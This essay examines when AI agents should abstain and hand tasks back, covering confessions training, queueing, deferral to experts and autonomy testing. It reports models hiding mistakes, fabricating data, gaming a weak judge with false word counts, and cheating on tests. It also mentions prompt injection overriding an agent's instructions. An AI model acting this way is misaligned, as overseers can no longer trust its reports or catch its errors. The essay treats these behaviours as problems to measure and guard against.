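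Concealed failure is a current problem. In *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, Constantin (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data.

With "confessions," OpenAI tries to reward honesty separately from the work itself. After finishing a response, the model writes a report that lists what the response should have achieved, whether it did so, and any uncertainties. A judge rewards this report only for honesty, and admitting failure does not reduce the reward for the original response.

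Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty should usually be the easiest way for a model to earn the reward for its confession. They imagine a model with a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating earns more reward on the task. If the model then lies in its confession, it might also fool the judge grading the confession half the time. But it could instead point to the exact line where it cheated, which the judge can easily confirm. Honesty earns more reward as long as the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time.

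They tested this with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and the judge was poor at counting words. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge became worse at detecting failures in the main answers. The same judge graded the confessions, yet the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100% during training.

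Results with a version of GPT-5 were also encouraging. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, reports that the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour in 11 of 12 tests. On five tests of factual hallucination, it hallucinated and confessed in 39.2% of cases, hallucinated without confessing in 2.9%, and confessed without having hallucinated in 11%.

It therefore admitted about 93% of its hallucinations and wrongly flagged about a fifth of its sound answers. Under the normal model, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.95, close to the 0.965 that agent B needs. An office could require a confession before releasing each answer and send the doubtful answers to a person. However, these tests were meant to induce misbehaviour, for example by asking about obscure facts, and a model may recognize an invented fact more easily than a subtle error in a long task.

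Barak and colleagues found that confessions were more likely to fail when the model was confused than when it had knowingly broken a rule. This is a serious limitation for agent B, because an agent that misunderstands a tax rule will sincerely report that it followed the rule. Confessions may also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about, and because they come after the work, they can't prevent a payment the agent has already made.

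If a developer penalizes a model for the behaviour it confesses to, the model can avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by confessing less. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that confessions may stop being useful for this reason, and notes that the researchers kept honesty training separate from task training.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) takes the separation further by putting the honest reporter in an add-on that is switched off while the model does its main work. Training the reporter therefore cannot change how the model performs the task, unlike training for confessions, which alters the weights that do the work. The add-on would probably still miss the kinds of failures that the model misses.

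## What happens to the tasks an agent hands back?

When an agent abstains, somebody else has to do the task, so abstention is useful only if that person has the time and the skill. Suppose a company runs 100 copies of agent B, which hands back 26% of its tasks, and each copy takes on four tasks an hour. People then receive 104 tasks an hour, which at six minutes each is full-time work for 10.4 people.

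If an ordinary task also takes a person six minutes, doing all 400 by hand would take 40 people, so the agents save about three quarters of the labour. But returned tasks are probably harder than average, and the person first has to find out what the agent has already done. If each returned task took 23 minutes, the company would need about 40 people again.

### Waiting for an answer

Eleven people could just keep up with 104 requests an hour if the requests arrived evenly. If they arrive at random and vary in length, some have to wait. The standard queueing formula gives

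average wait = P × s / (n − a)

where a is the workload (10.4 people), n is the number of people on duty, s is the average time per request, and P is the chance that a request has to wait. With 11 people, P is 80% and the average wait is eight minutes. A twelfth person cuts it to two minutes.

The formula also assumes that anyone on duty can answer any request. Many of the stops Anthropic recorded in Claude Code don't meet that assumption, because the user had to choose between approaches or supply a password. If the company split its requests evenly among 11 people who couldn't help each other, the average wait would rise from eight minutes to 104.

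Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it did so more often than users interrupted it. If agent B's hand-back rate doubled on harder work, the company would need about 21 people. But better agents may need less help. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled.

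Anthropic takes the increase in questions as a sign that Claude is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty. It also cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, that some questions may be unnecessary, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude Code proposes a plan before acting, may affect the numbers. A count of stops can't show whether Claude was right to stop, because nobody knows how the same tasks would have gone if it had continued.

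### When many agents stop at once

If the 100 agents stopped independently, about 95% of hours would bring between 87 and 121 requests. But copies of the same agent tend to stop for the same reasons. Suppose the company's bank goes offline for an hour and the agents hand back all 400 payments. The average hand-back rate for a 40-hour week rises only from 26% to 28%, but the backlog can last much longer than the outage.

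| People on duty | Average wait in a normal hour | Backlog after the outage | Working hours to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 8 minutes | 290 requests | 48 |
| 12 | 2 minutes | 280 requests | 18 |
| 13 | under 1 minute | 270 requests | 10 |
| 20 | almost none | 200 requests | 2 |

Eleven people can answer 110 requests an hour, so once normal work resumes, they can clear only six an hour from the backlog. The loss from an escalation therefore depends on how many other agents are waiting, although the earlier formula treated it as fixed.

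On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to the congestion.

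Some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo temporarily suspended the service. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had asked the company to remove the cars after hearing that they were obstructing emergency vehicles (The San Francisco Standard, 2025).

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. But a stopping rule that is safe for one agent may be unsafe for a fleet, because many cars pausing at dark signals at once can block the streets.

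Waymo responded by giving every car information about regional outages, so that the cars would cross more decisively. An office could similarly group identical requests, so that the first clerk to learn that the bank is offline can tell all 100 agents. But a car that asks less often may sometimes cross when a check would have stopped it. Waymo doesn't give the number of requests, the length of the delays, or how often a check changed what a car did, so we can't tell from its account how large that risk is.

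### Handing over where the person is better

A confidence threshold sends people the tasks an agent is unsure about, even if people do those tasks worse. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) give the example of a skin cancer detection model that is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even less accurate on these, the model should make the diagnosis despite its uncertainty. They propose *learning to defer*, in which a model uses the person's record as well as its own to learn when to hand over a case. If the person is equally reliable on every case, this becomes the usual approach of abstaining when confidence is low.

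Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove what the best rule is when only errors matter. Let q(x) be the model's chance of being right on case x, and h(x) the person's chance. The model should hand over whenever

q(x) ≤ h(x)

If the person's time costs c and an error costs L, handing a task back is worthwhile only when the person's chance of getting it right exceeds the agent's by more than c/L. This is the earlier threshold for an imperfect helper, except that the helper's reliability now varies from task to task. In these invented figures, L is 20c, so the person has to be more than five percentage points better.

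| Type of invoice | Agent right | Clerk right | Pay only above 95% confidence | Compare agent and clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 97% | agent pays | agent pays |
| Handwritten | 90% | 99% | clerk | clerk |
| Foreign tax | 70% | 60% | clerk | agent pays |

For the foreign invoices, the agent is the better of two poor choices. A 30% chance of an error that costs 20c is an expected loss of 6c, so the office should probably find a tax specialist.

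A model trained to account for a person's strengths can also concentrate on the cases the person gets wrong. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on small photographs in ten categories, with a simulated human who was right about 95.2% of the time. When they trained the model separately and then compared its confidence with the human's, the combined system was right 95.1% of the time, no better than the human alone. Their own method reached 96.3%, but it sent 48% of the photographs to the human, more than twice the other system's share of about 21%.

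Handing over cases can also widen the gap in error rates between groups. In another test by the same researchers, a classifier's rate of wrongly flagging tweets as offensive or hateful was 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. The gap was three points for the simulated reviewer, but 45 points when the researchers combined the two by comparing their confidence.

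### A test on medical images

Most offices can't retrain an agent they buy from an outside developer. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a Google system that works with an existing diagnostic model without retraining it. CoDoC learns from past cases with the model's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. It estimates whether the model or the clinicians are more often right at each score, and refers a new case to the clinicians if its score falls in a range where they do better.

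In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. On past mammograms from 25,856 women, CoDoC detected cancer as well as this process did, but recalled 41 women per 1,000 for further tests instead of 48. It also reduced human readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7.

For tuberculosis, all five commercial AI systems tested were more accurate than the radiologists. CoDoC still improved three of them, because the radiologists were right about some of the cases those systems got wrong. It did not improve the two strongest. To see whether a better rule might have helped, the researchers fitted a far more flexible one directly to the test cases, which normally overstates performance. Even this rule brought almost no improvement. Handing cases to a less accurate helper can therefore be useful, but only if the helper is right about some cases the system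 gets wrong and the confidence score can identify those cases.

These were simulations of what Google DeepMind (2023) describes as hypothetical settings, using readings clinicians had already made in their normal work. The simulations assume that a clinician would give the same reading after learning that an AI system had handed back the case.

### How well people do on the cases they receive

That assumption failed in an experiment by Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. They asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. An AI model had deferred on every photograph, but the participants did not know it had deferred on all of them. With each photograph, they saw a note that the model had deferred, the model's guess, both, or neither. The table shows how often the participants were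 right.

| | Model's guess hidden | Model's guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| No note that the model deferred | 58.4% | about 56% (derived) |
| Note that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 59% (derived) |

Bondi and colleagues suggest that the note made people expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder. A wrong guess lowered people's accuracy more than a right guess raised it. Without the note, people who saw a wrong guess were right only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. The researchers don't expect the same pattern in every task, and two wildlife experts who took the survey responded somewhat differently.

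All these scores are low for people. Individual volunteers were right 96% of the time on the larger collection the photographs came from. The comparison is rough, because the volunteers were different people and the researchers had chosen photographs so that the model was wrong on half. But the participants also did worse on the photographs the model got wrong (about 50%) than on those it got right (66%). An office that estimates its clerks' accuracy from ordinary invoices will probably overestimate how well they handle the ones the agent hands back.

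Telling people about a deferral can also mislead them. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute breathing failure, which can have up to three causes at once. For some patients, an AI model showed its prediction for some causes and the message "the model defers to you" for the others. The table covers only the decisions on which the model was wrong or had deferred.

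| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Model shows its wrong opinion | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Model defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferring removed the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians missed more needed treatments than when they worked alone. They may have taken the model's abstention on a cause to mean that the patient did not have it, even though they had to tick a box confirming that abstention did not mean this. Among clinicians who had used such tools before, the rate of missed treatments was only two percentage points higher than when they worked alone, compared with 13 points higher among the others, so experience may help. However, the experienced group also included more physicians, and the study was not designed to compare groups.

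An invoice agent that fills in every field except the tax could cause the same mistake if the clerk takes the blank to mean that no tax is due. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose that an agent name exactly what is missing when it pauses, then ask the user, run one limited check, or hand over the task. It should also record the unmet condition and what it did about it.

The Serengeti results suggest that when an agent hands back a task, it should leave out its guess about the disputed point. This is harder on a long task, because a person who takes over halfway has to know what the agent has done, and the record of that work may contain the assumption that made it go wrong. Both experiments used single decisions, so they don't show how people would handle such a record.

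### Do people keep the skill to take over?

Over time, the people who receive the hard cases may become worse at handling them. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) made this argument about operators in automated factories and aircraft cockpits. Skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge less efficiently when they seldom need it. Yet an operator usually has to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

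Bainbridge adds that the operators of the time had learned their skills by running the process by hand, which their successors would never do. The same may apply to an accounts office, where the present clerks learned the tax rules on thousands of easy invoices, but a clerk hired after the agents arrive will mostly see invoices the agents could not handle.

An operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Some manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. People who take over from agents may need similar time, since the longest uninterrupted runs in Claude Code exceeded 45 minutes by January 2026. The staffing example's estimate of six minutes per request may therefore be too low, and the savings disappear at 23 minutes.

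Frequent requests at least keep people in practice, as Bainbridge notes about frequent alarms. Agent B's clerks handle 26% of the work, but clerks whose agent hands back only 1% would soon be out of practice. The most successful automation may therefore need the most investment in training the clerks who work with it.

Recent evidence from medicine supports the argument, though not conclusively. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI before and after they began using it routinely in other procedures. The study covered 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors in Poland, The Decoder reports. Without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before its routine use and 22.4% afterwards, a drop of about a fifth.

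The study was observational, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may also have changed. It involved only one AI system, which assisted the doctors and did not take over their cases. An agent that completes most tasks alone gives people less practice, so they could lose more skill, but the study did not test this.

Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. In the staffing example, the company could give its clerks 5% of all tasks, chosen from those the agents would otherwise complete. That is 20 extra tasks an hour, or the full-time work of two more people.

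## What evidence would justify giving such an agent more independence?

Before an office stops checking an agent's work, it needs evidence that the agent hands back the right tasks and stops before it does damage. Driverless cars and a program that reads chest X-rays are precedents, because both may work without supervision only if they stop at their limits.

### What a driverless car has to prove

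SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over within seconds. At Level 4 nobody has to be ready, and the system must be able to bring the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*, which J3016 defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces crash risk when the trip cannot or should not continue.

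In J3016, driving and stopping are separate functions, and a system may be capable of the first but not the second. A car that can pull over by itself only when there is a clear shoulder is still at Level 3. An agent that asks a question halfway through an operation and needs a quick answer is much like that car. The equivalent of Level 4 would be an agent that can leave everything in order and wait days for an answer.

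However, J3016 does not require manufacturers to prove this, or impose any other requirements. They assign the level based on what they designed the system to do. SAE International adds that no complete set of tests could verify a level.

Regulators set the burden of proof. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor its performance in use. Countries can still object to one of the legal texts, because a United Nations notice (2026) gives them six months to respond to a draft received on 28 July.

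These rules rely more on monitoring and a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) than on tests with a pass mark, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. Draft guidance on the same site sets the minimum at the safety of a competent and careful human driver and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply that standard.

### What counts as a safe stop

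Under J3016, a minimal risk condition may mean reaching the shoulder or just stopping in the current lane, depending on the failure and the surroundings. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) points out that if any stop the system can manage counts, every system that stops has met the standard, and the difference between Levels 3 and 4 disappears.

The post proposes distinguishing the best stop a system can make from the stop we should expect of it, given the state of the road and the rest of the vehicle. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane is the best any driver could do. If a collision with a deer destroys the system's sensors, stopping in the lane may be all the system can do, but it has still failed, because the car could have reached the shoulder.

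The same distinction applies to agents. Suppose an agent is moving 500 supplier records to a new database and stops halfway because its confidence in its work has fallen too low. If a competent clerk would have restored the old records before stopping, an agent that leaves half the suppliers in each database has not stopped safely. If the database has crashed, nobody could have done better. An office should therefore write down the expected safe state for each kind of task before it tests an agent, regardless of what the agent can do.

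The driving rules are less specific than this. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they define when a vehicle must reach such a condition, but not how it should do so or exactly where it should end up. In April 2026, SAE noted that the text did not require manufacturers to report a stop in an unsafe place (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

An ISO standard (2024) covers the stopping maneuver but leaves out how the system detects a failure and decides to stop, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible causes. For agent B, the decision to stop matters most. The driving precedent is therefore more useful for deciding what an agent should do once it stops than for showing that it stops at the right times.

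### An X-ray reader that reports only normal images

Oxipit's ChestLink comes closer to agent B. It reports a chest X-ray by itself only when it classifies the image as normal with high confidence, and it leaves all other images to radiologists. Stopping safely is easy here because radiologists would have read the image anyway and nothing has been done to the patient.

The evidence also needs to support only a narrow claim, that almost none of the images ChestLink reports as normal contain something a radiologist should have reported. ChestLink does not have to diagnose any disease. A normal image that it passes to a radiologist is a false alarm, which takes only the time the radiologist would usually spend on it.

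Evidence from one hospital may still not hold in another. To use invented figures, suppose a system like ChestLink wrongly clears 1% of abnormal images and correctly clears 40% of normal ones.

| Per 1,000 images | Hospital, 30% abnormal | Screening clinic, 5% abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images cleared | 280 | 380 |
| Abnormal images cleared | 3 | 0.5 |
| Selective risk | 1.1% | 0.13% |

The system behaves identically in both places, but its selective risk is eight times as high in the hospital. An agent's test results likewise apply only when the mix of easy and hard tasks is similar to the test's.

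A general agent lacks most of what makes these two cases manageable. ChestLink makes one kind of decision about one kind of image. A Level 4 car operates only within its *operational design domain*, the set of roads, speeds and weather for which its maker designed it. J3016 notes that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades because their surroundings are simple. A general agent might pay an invoice, edit a contract and delete some files in one afternoon, each with a different safe state. Its errors can also be harder to see than a crash. An office can come closest to these precedents by testing and approving an agent for one class of task at a time.

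### A test for one class of task

An office that wants its agent to pay domestic invoices without review could proceed like this:

1. It defines the class, for example invoices under $5,000 from suppliers already on file, and the expected safe state after a stop.
2. It sets the acceptable rate of silent failures from their cost. If a wrong payment costs $500 on average and the office will accept an expected loss of 50 cents per payment, the limit is 0.1% of accepted tasks.
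3. It collects fresh tasks that nobody used to train the agent or set its threshold. The main sample has the same mix as real work. A separate set contains tasks beyond the agent's ability, such as those it has repeatedly failed with all the necessary information and permissions.
4. It runs the agent in a copy of its systems. Whenever the agent stops, the office records the stop and then makes the agent continue in a second copy, to find out whether it would have failed.
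5. It records silent failures, coverage and false alarms. For each stop, it also records how many steps came after the evidence of a problem was sufficient, and whether any damage came first.
6. It repeats the test under changed conditions, and again whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change.

The office should also measure how often its clerks make the same errors. If they get 0.3% of these payments wrong, a limit of 0.1% is stricter than current practice, and the office might reasonably relax it.

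The hard tasks must stay separate from the main sample, because if they were included, the failure rate would no longer reflect ordinary work. They test whether the agent notices when it lacks the ability to do a task, while paired tasks can test whether it notices missing information or permission.

Grading also needs care. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite work showing that some graders give the same zero to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a credit card number, and a finding that an agent returning empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench. To judge the quality of a stop, they count how often an agent names the specific missing condition. A clerk can act much faster on "the order number is missing" than on "I need more information". Without their software checks or any safety instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 named the missing condition in about 96% of its stops and Llama 3.1 8B in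 about 49%.

Rabanser and colleagues provide a model for testing agents under changed conditions. They gave agents five rewordings of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and altered the names and formats of data. Most models coped well with the faults and format changes, but many did worse when only the wording changed. An office that tested its agent only against outages would miss this weakness. The changes imitated ordinary variation and accidents, so an office that expects fraudulent invoices needs a separate test in which people try to deceive the agent.

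The test needs to be repeated after an update because newer models are not always more reliable, as several of the same researchers argue in Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026).

### How many tasks the test needs

If the true silent-failure rate among accepted tasks is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tasks is (1 − r)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that r is at most 0.1%, the office needs

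0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

That is about 3,000 accepted tasks without a silent failure. If the agent accepts 70% of its tasks, the office has to assign it about 4,300. At five minutes each, checking them all would take one person about nine weeks.

A test that allows no failures will also reject many good agents. The last column of the table below gives the chance that an agent with a true failure rate of 0.03%, well within the limit, would pass.

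| Silent failures allowed | Accepted tasks needed | Assigned tasks at 70% coverage | Chance that the good agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 4,300 | 41% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 6,800 | 58% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 9,000 | 71% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 15,000 | 90% |

The office has to choose a row before the test starts. If it extends the test after each failure, a bad agent gets extra chances to pass, and the 95% no longer holds.

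Abstention lowers the ability an agent needs but not the amount of evidence. An agent that never abstains must succeed on 99.9% of all tasks to meet the limit, while an agent with a raw success rate of 80% could meet it at 70% coverage. To show that they meet the limit, both agents need 3,000 accepted tasks without a failure, and the one that abstains must be assigned more tasks to reach that number.

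The weaker agent must also be very good at telling which tasks it will fail. Under the normal model used earlier, an agent with an 80% success rate needs an AUROC of about 0.997 to reach a 0.1% failure rate on attempted tasks at 70% coverage. Agent B, at 0.965, would have to cut its coverage from 74% to about 26%, and the test would then take about 11,500 assigned tasks. Agent B would only just meet the limit, so it would still fail the zero-failure test 95% of the time.

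The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. Suppose the 3,000 invoices come from only 60 suppliers, and the agent either handles a supplier's format correctly every time or gets it wrong every time. The office has then in effect tested 60 cases, and a perfect record shows only that the agent mishandles at most about 5% of suppliers. Running each invoice five times shows whether the agent behaves consistently, but it doesn't add any suppliers to the test.

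The required sample grows in inverse proportion to the limit, so a limit of 0.001% takes about 300,000 accepted tasks. Rabanser and colleagues note that US aviation regulators aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing that by testing alone would take about three billion hours without such an error. For limits this low, developers have to argue partly from the design, such as from backup systems and the ways each component can fail. This may be one reason the driving rules put so much weight on a safety case.

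Evidence can also accumulate gradually. While clerks still pay every invoice, the agent can propose a payment for each one, and the office can compare its proposals with what the clerks paid. Once the agent works alone, someone must still check a random sample of the payments it accepts, since silent failures trigger no alert. An office that checks 500 accepted payments a month would need six months to check another 3,000, and would have to start again if the model changed in the meantime.

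### Whether the action can be undone

The limit on silent failures depends on how much harm each one does, which depends heavily on whether someone can reverse it. Permission should therefore vary by action. An agent might be free to read files and draft payments but need approval to send money.

Such approvals may be rare. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agent actions appeared irreversible, based on a sample of 998,481 tool calls. If those actions were spread evenly, a task with 100 tool calls would have about a 55% chance of containing at least one, and would need less than one approval on average, compared with 100 if every call needed approval.

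The figure may not apply to a particular office's work. Claude classified each call from its context and could not always distinguish real actions from simulated ones. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where earlier versions of a file are often easy to restore, and the sample overrepresents tasks with many calls. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which some offices do many times a day.

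The estimate also describes agents that people were often supervising. Anthropic found signs of a human in the loop for 73% of calls, though the true share is probably lower. The measured share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for highly complex ones.

An office can make some actions reversible, by holding payments for two days or moving deleted files to an archive. Suppose a wrong payment costs 100c if nobody reverses it, where c is again the cost of an escalation. If a check during the two-day hold catches 90% of wrong payments, and reversing each one costs 2c, the average cost of an error falls to

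0.9 × 2c + 0.1 × 100c = 11.8c

Reversibility, unlike abstention, reduces the amount of evidence required. When actions are reversible, Chow's rule lets the agent act above 91.5% confidence instead of 99%. For the same expected loss, the acceptable rate of silent failures rises from 0.1% to about 0.85%, so the test requires about 350 accepted tasks without a failure instead of 3,000.

Holding or reversing an agent's actions works only if somebody finds the errors in time. If the office reconciles its accounts once a month, a two-day hold delays the payments and catches almost no errors. The Princeton University response calls rollback and undo especially important when agents act without review, but a check still has to detect the error and trigger them.

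### Substitute or complement?

None of the main positions in this debate is that good abstention alone justifies more independence. Rabanser and colleagues treat predictability as a requirement alongside consistency, robustness and safety. They suggest that an organization could require minimum scores before moving an agent from trials to real work. Under such a rule, an agent that recognized its failures well could still be rejected for breaking safety constraints.

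They also leave safety out of their overall score, because averaging would hide rare disasters. The score averages predictability with consistency and robustness, so a strength in one can offset a weakness in another. They advise deployers to look at the individual measures most relevant to their work.

Anthropic describes an agent's own stops as a complement to outside safeguards such as permission systems and human oversight. But it opposes rules that would require people to approve every action, which it says would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It instead emphasizes whether people can monitor the agent effectively and intervene. By that standard, an agent with a good record could work with fewer approvals, as long as someone could still intervene. Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in fewer approvals, although interruptions do slow work down.

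Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian rely least on the model's judgment, mainly because a malicious message can make an agent ignore its instructions but cannot switch off checks in separate software. They also argue that product, legal and operational policy should determine which actions need approval, because a model can misjudge what is sensitive.

They add that selective prediction was designed for single decisions, an objection that has less force against a test of whole tasks.

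The permission checks and the agent's own confidence guard against different failures. Passing the test described above could therefore justify ending routine review of one class of invoices, but not removing the permission checks, since good performance on ordinary invoices is little evidence of how an agent responds to an attacker.

The demand for near-perfect success is most persuasive where an agent cannot stop safely. An aircraft, for example, cannot halt in midair while its software waits for advice. Under Chow's rule, if the harm from stopping (c) equals the harm from failing (L), the threshold for acting, 1 − c/L, falls to zero. The agent should then always act, and only its raw success rate matters. Abstention becomes useful again only if a backup system or human pilot can take over in time.

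The Princeton University response comes closest to this position, though its reason is the high stakes, not the lack of a safe way to stop. It predicts that agents working autonomously in critical infrastructure, or where public safety is at risk, will need the same 99.9% to 99.999% range given in the essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan.

Abstention can help an agent reach those percentages only if they measure success on the tasks it accepts, rather than on all assigned tasks. A weaker agent could then qualify by handing back enough of the tasks it is unsure about. That measure makes sense for invoices, which can wait for a clerk, but not for keeping a power grid stable, which requires a response whether or not the agent is confident.
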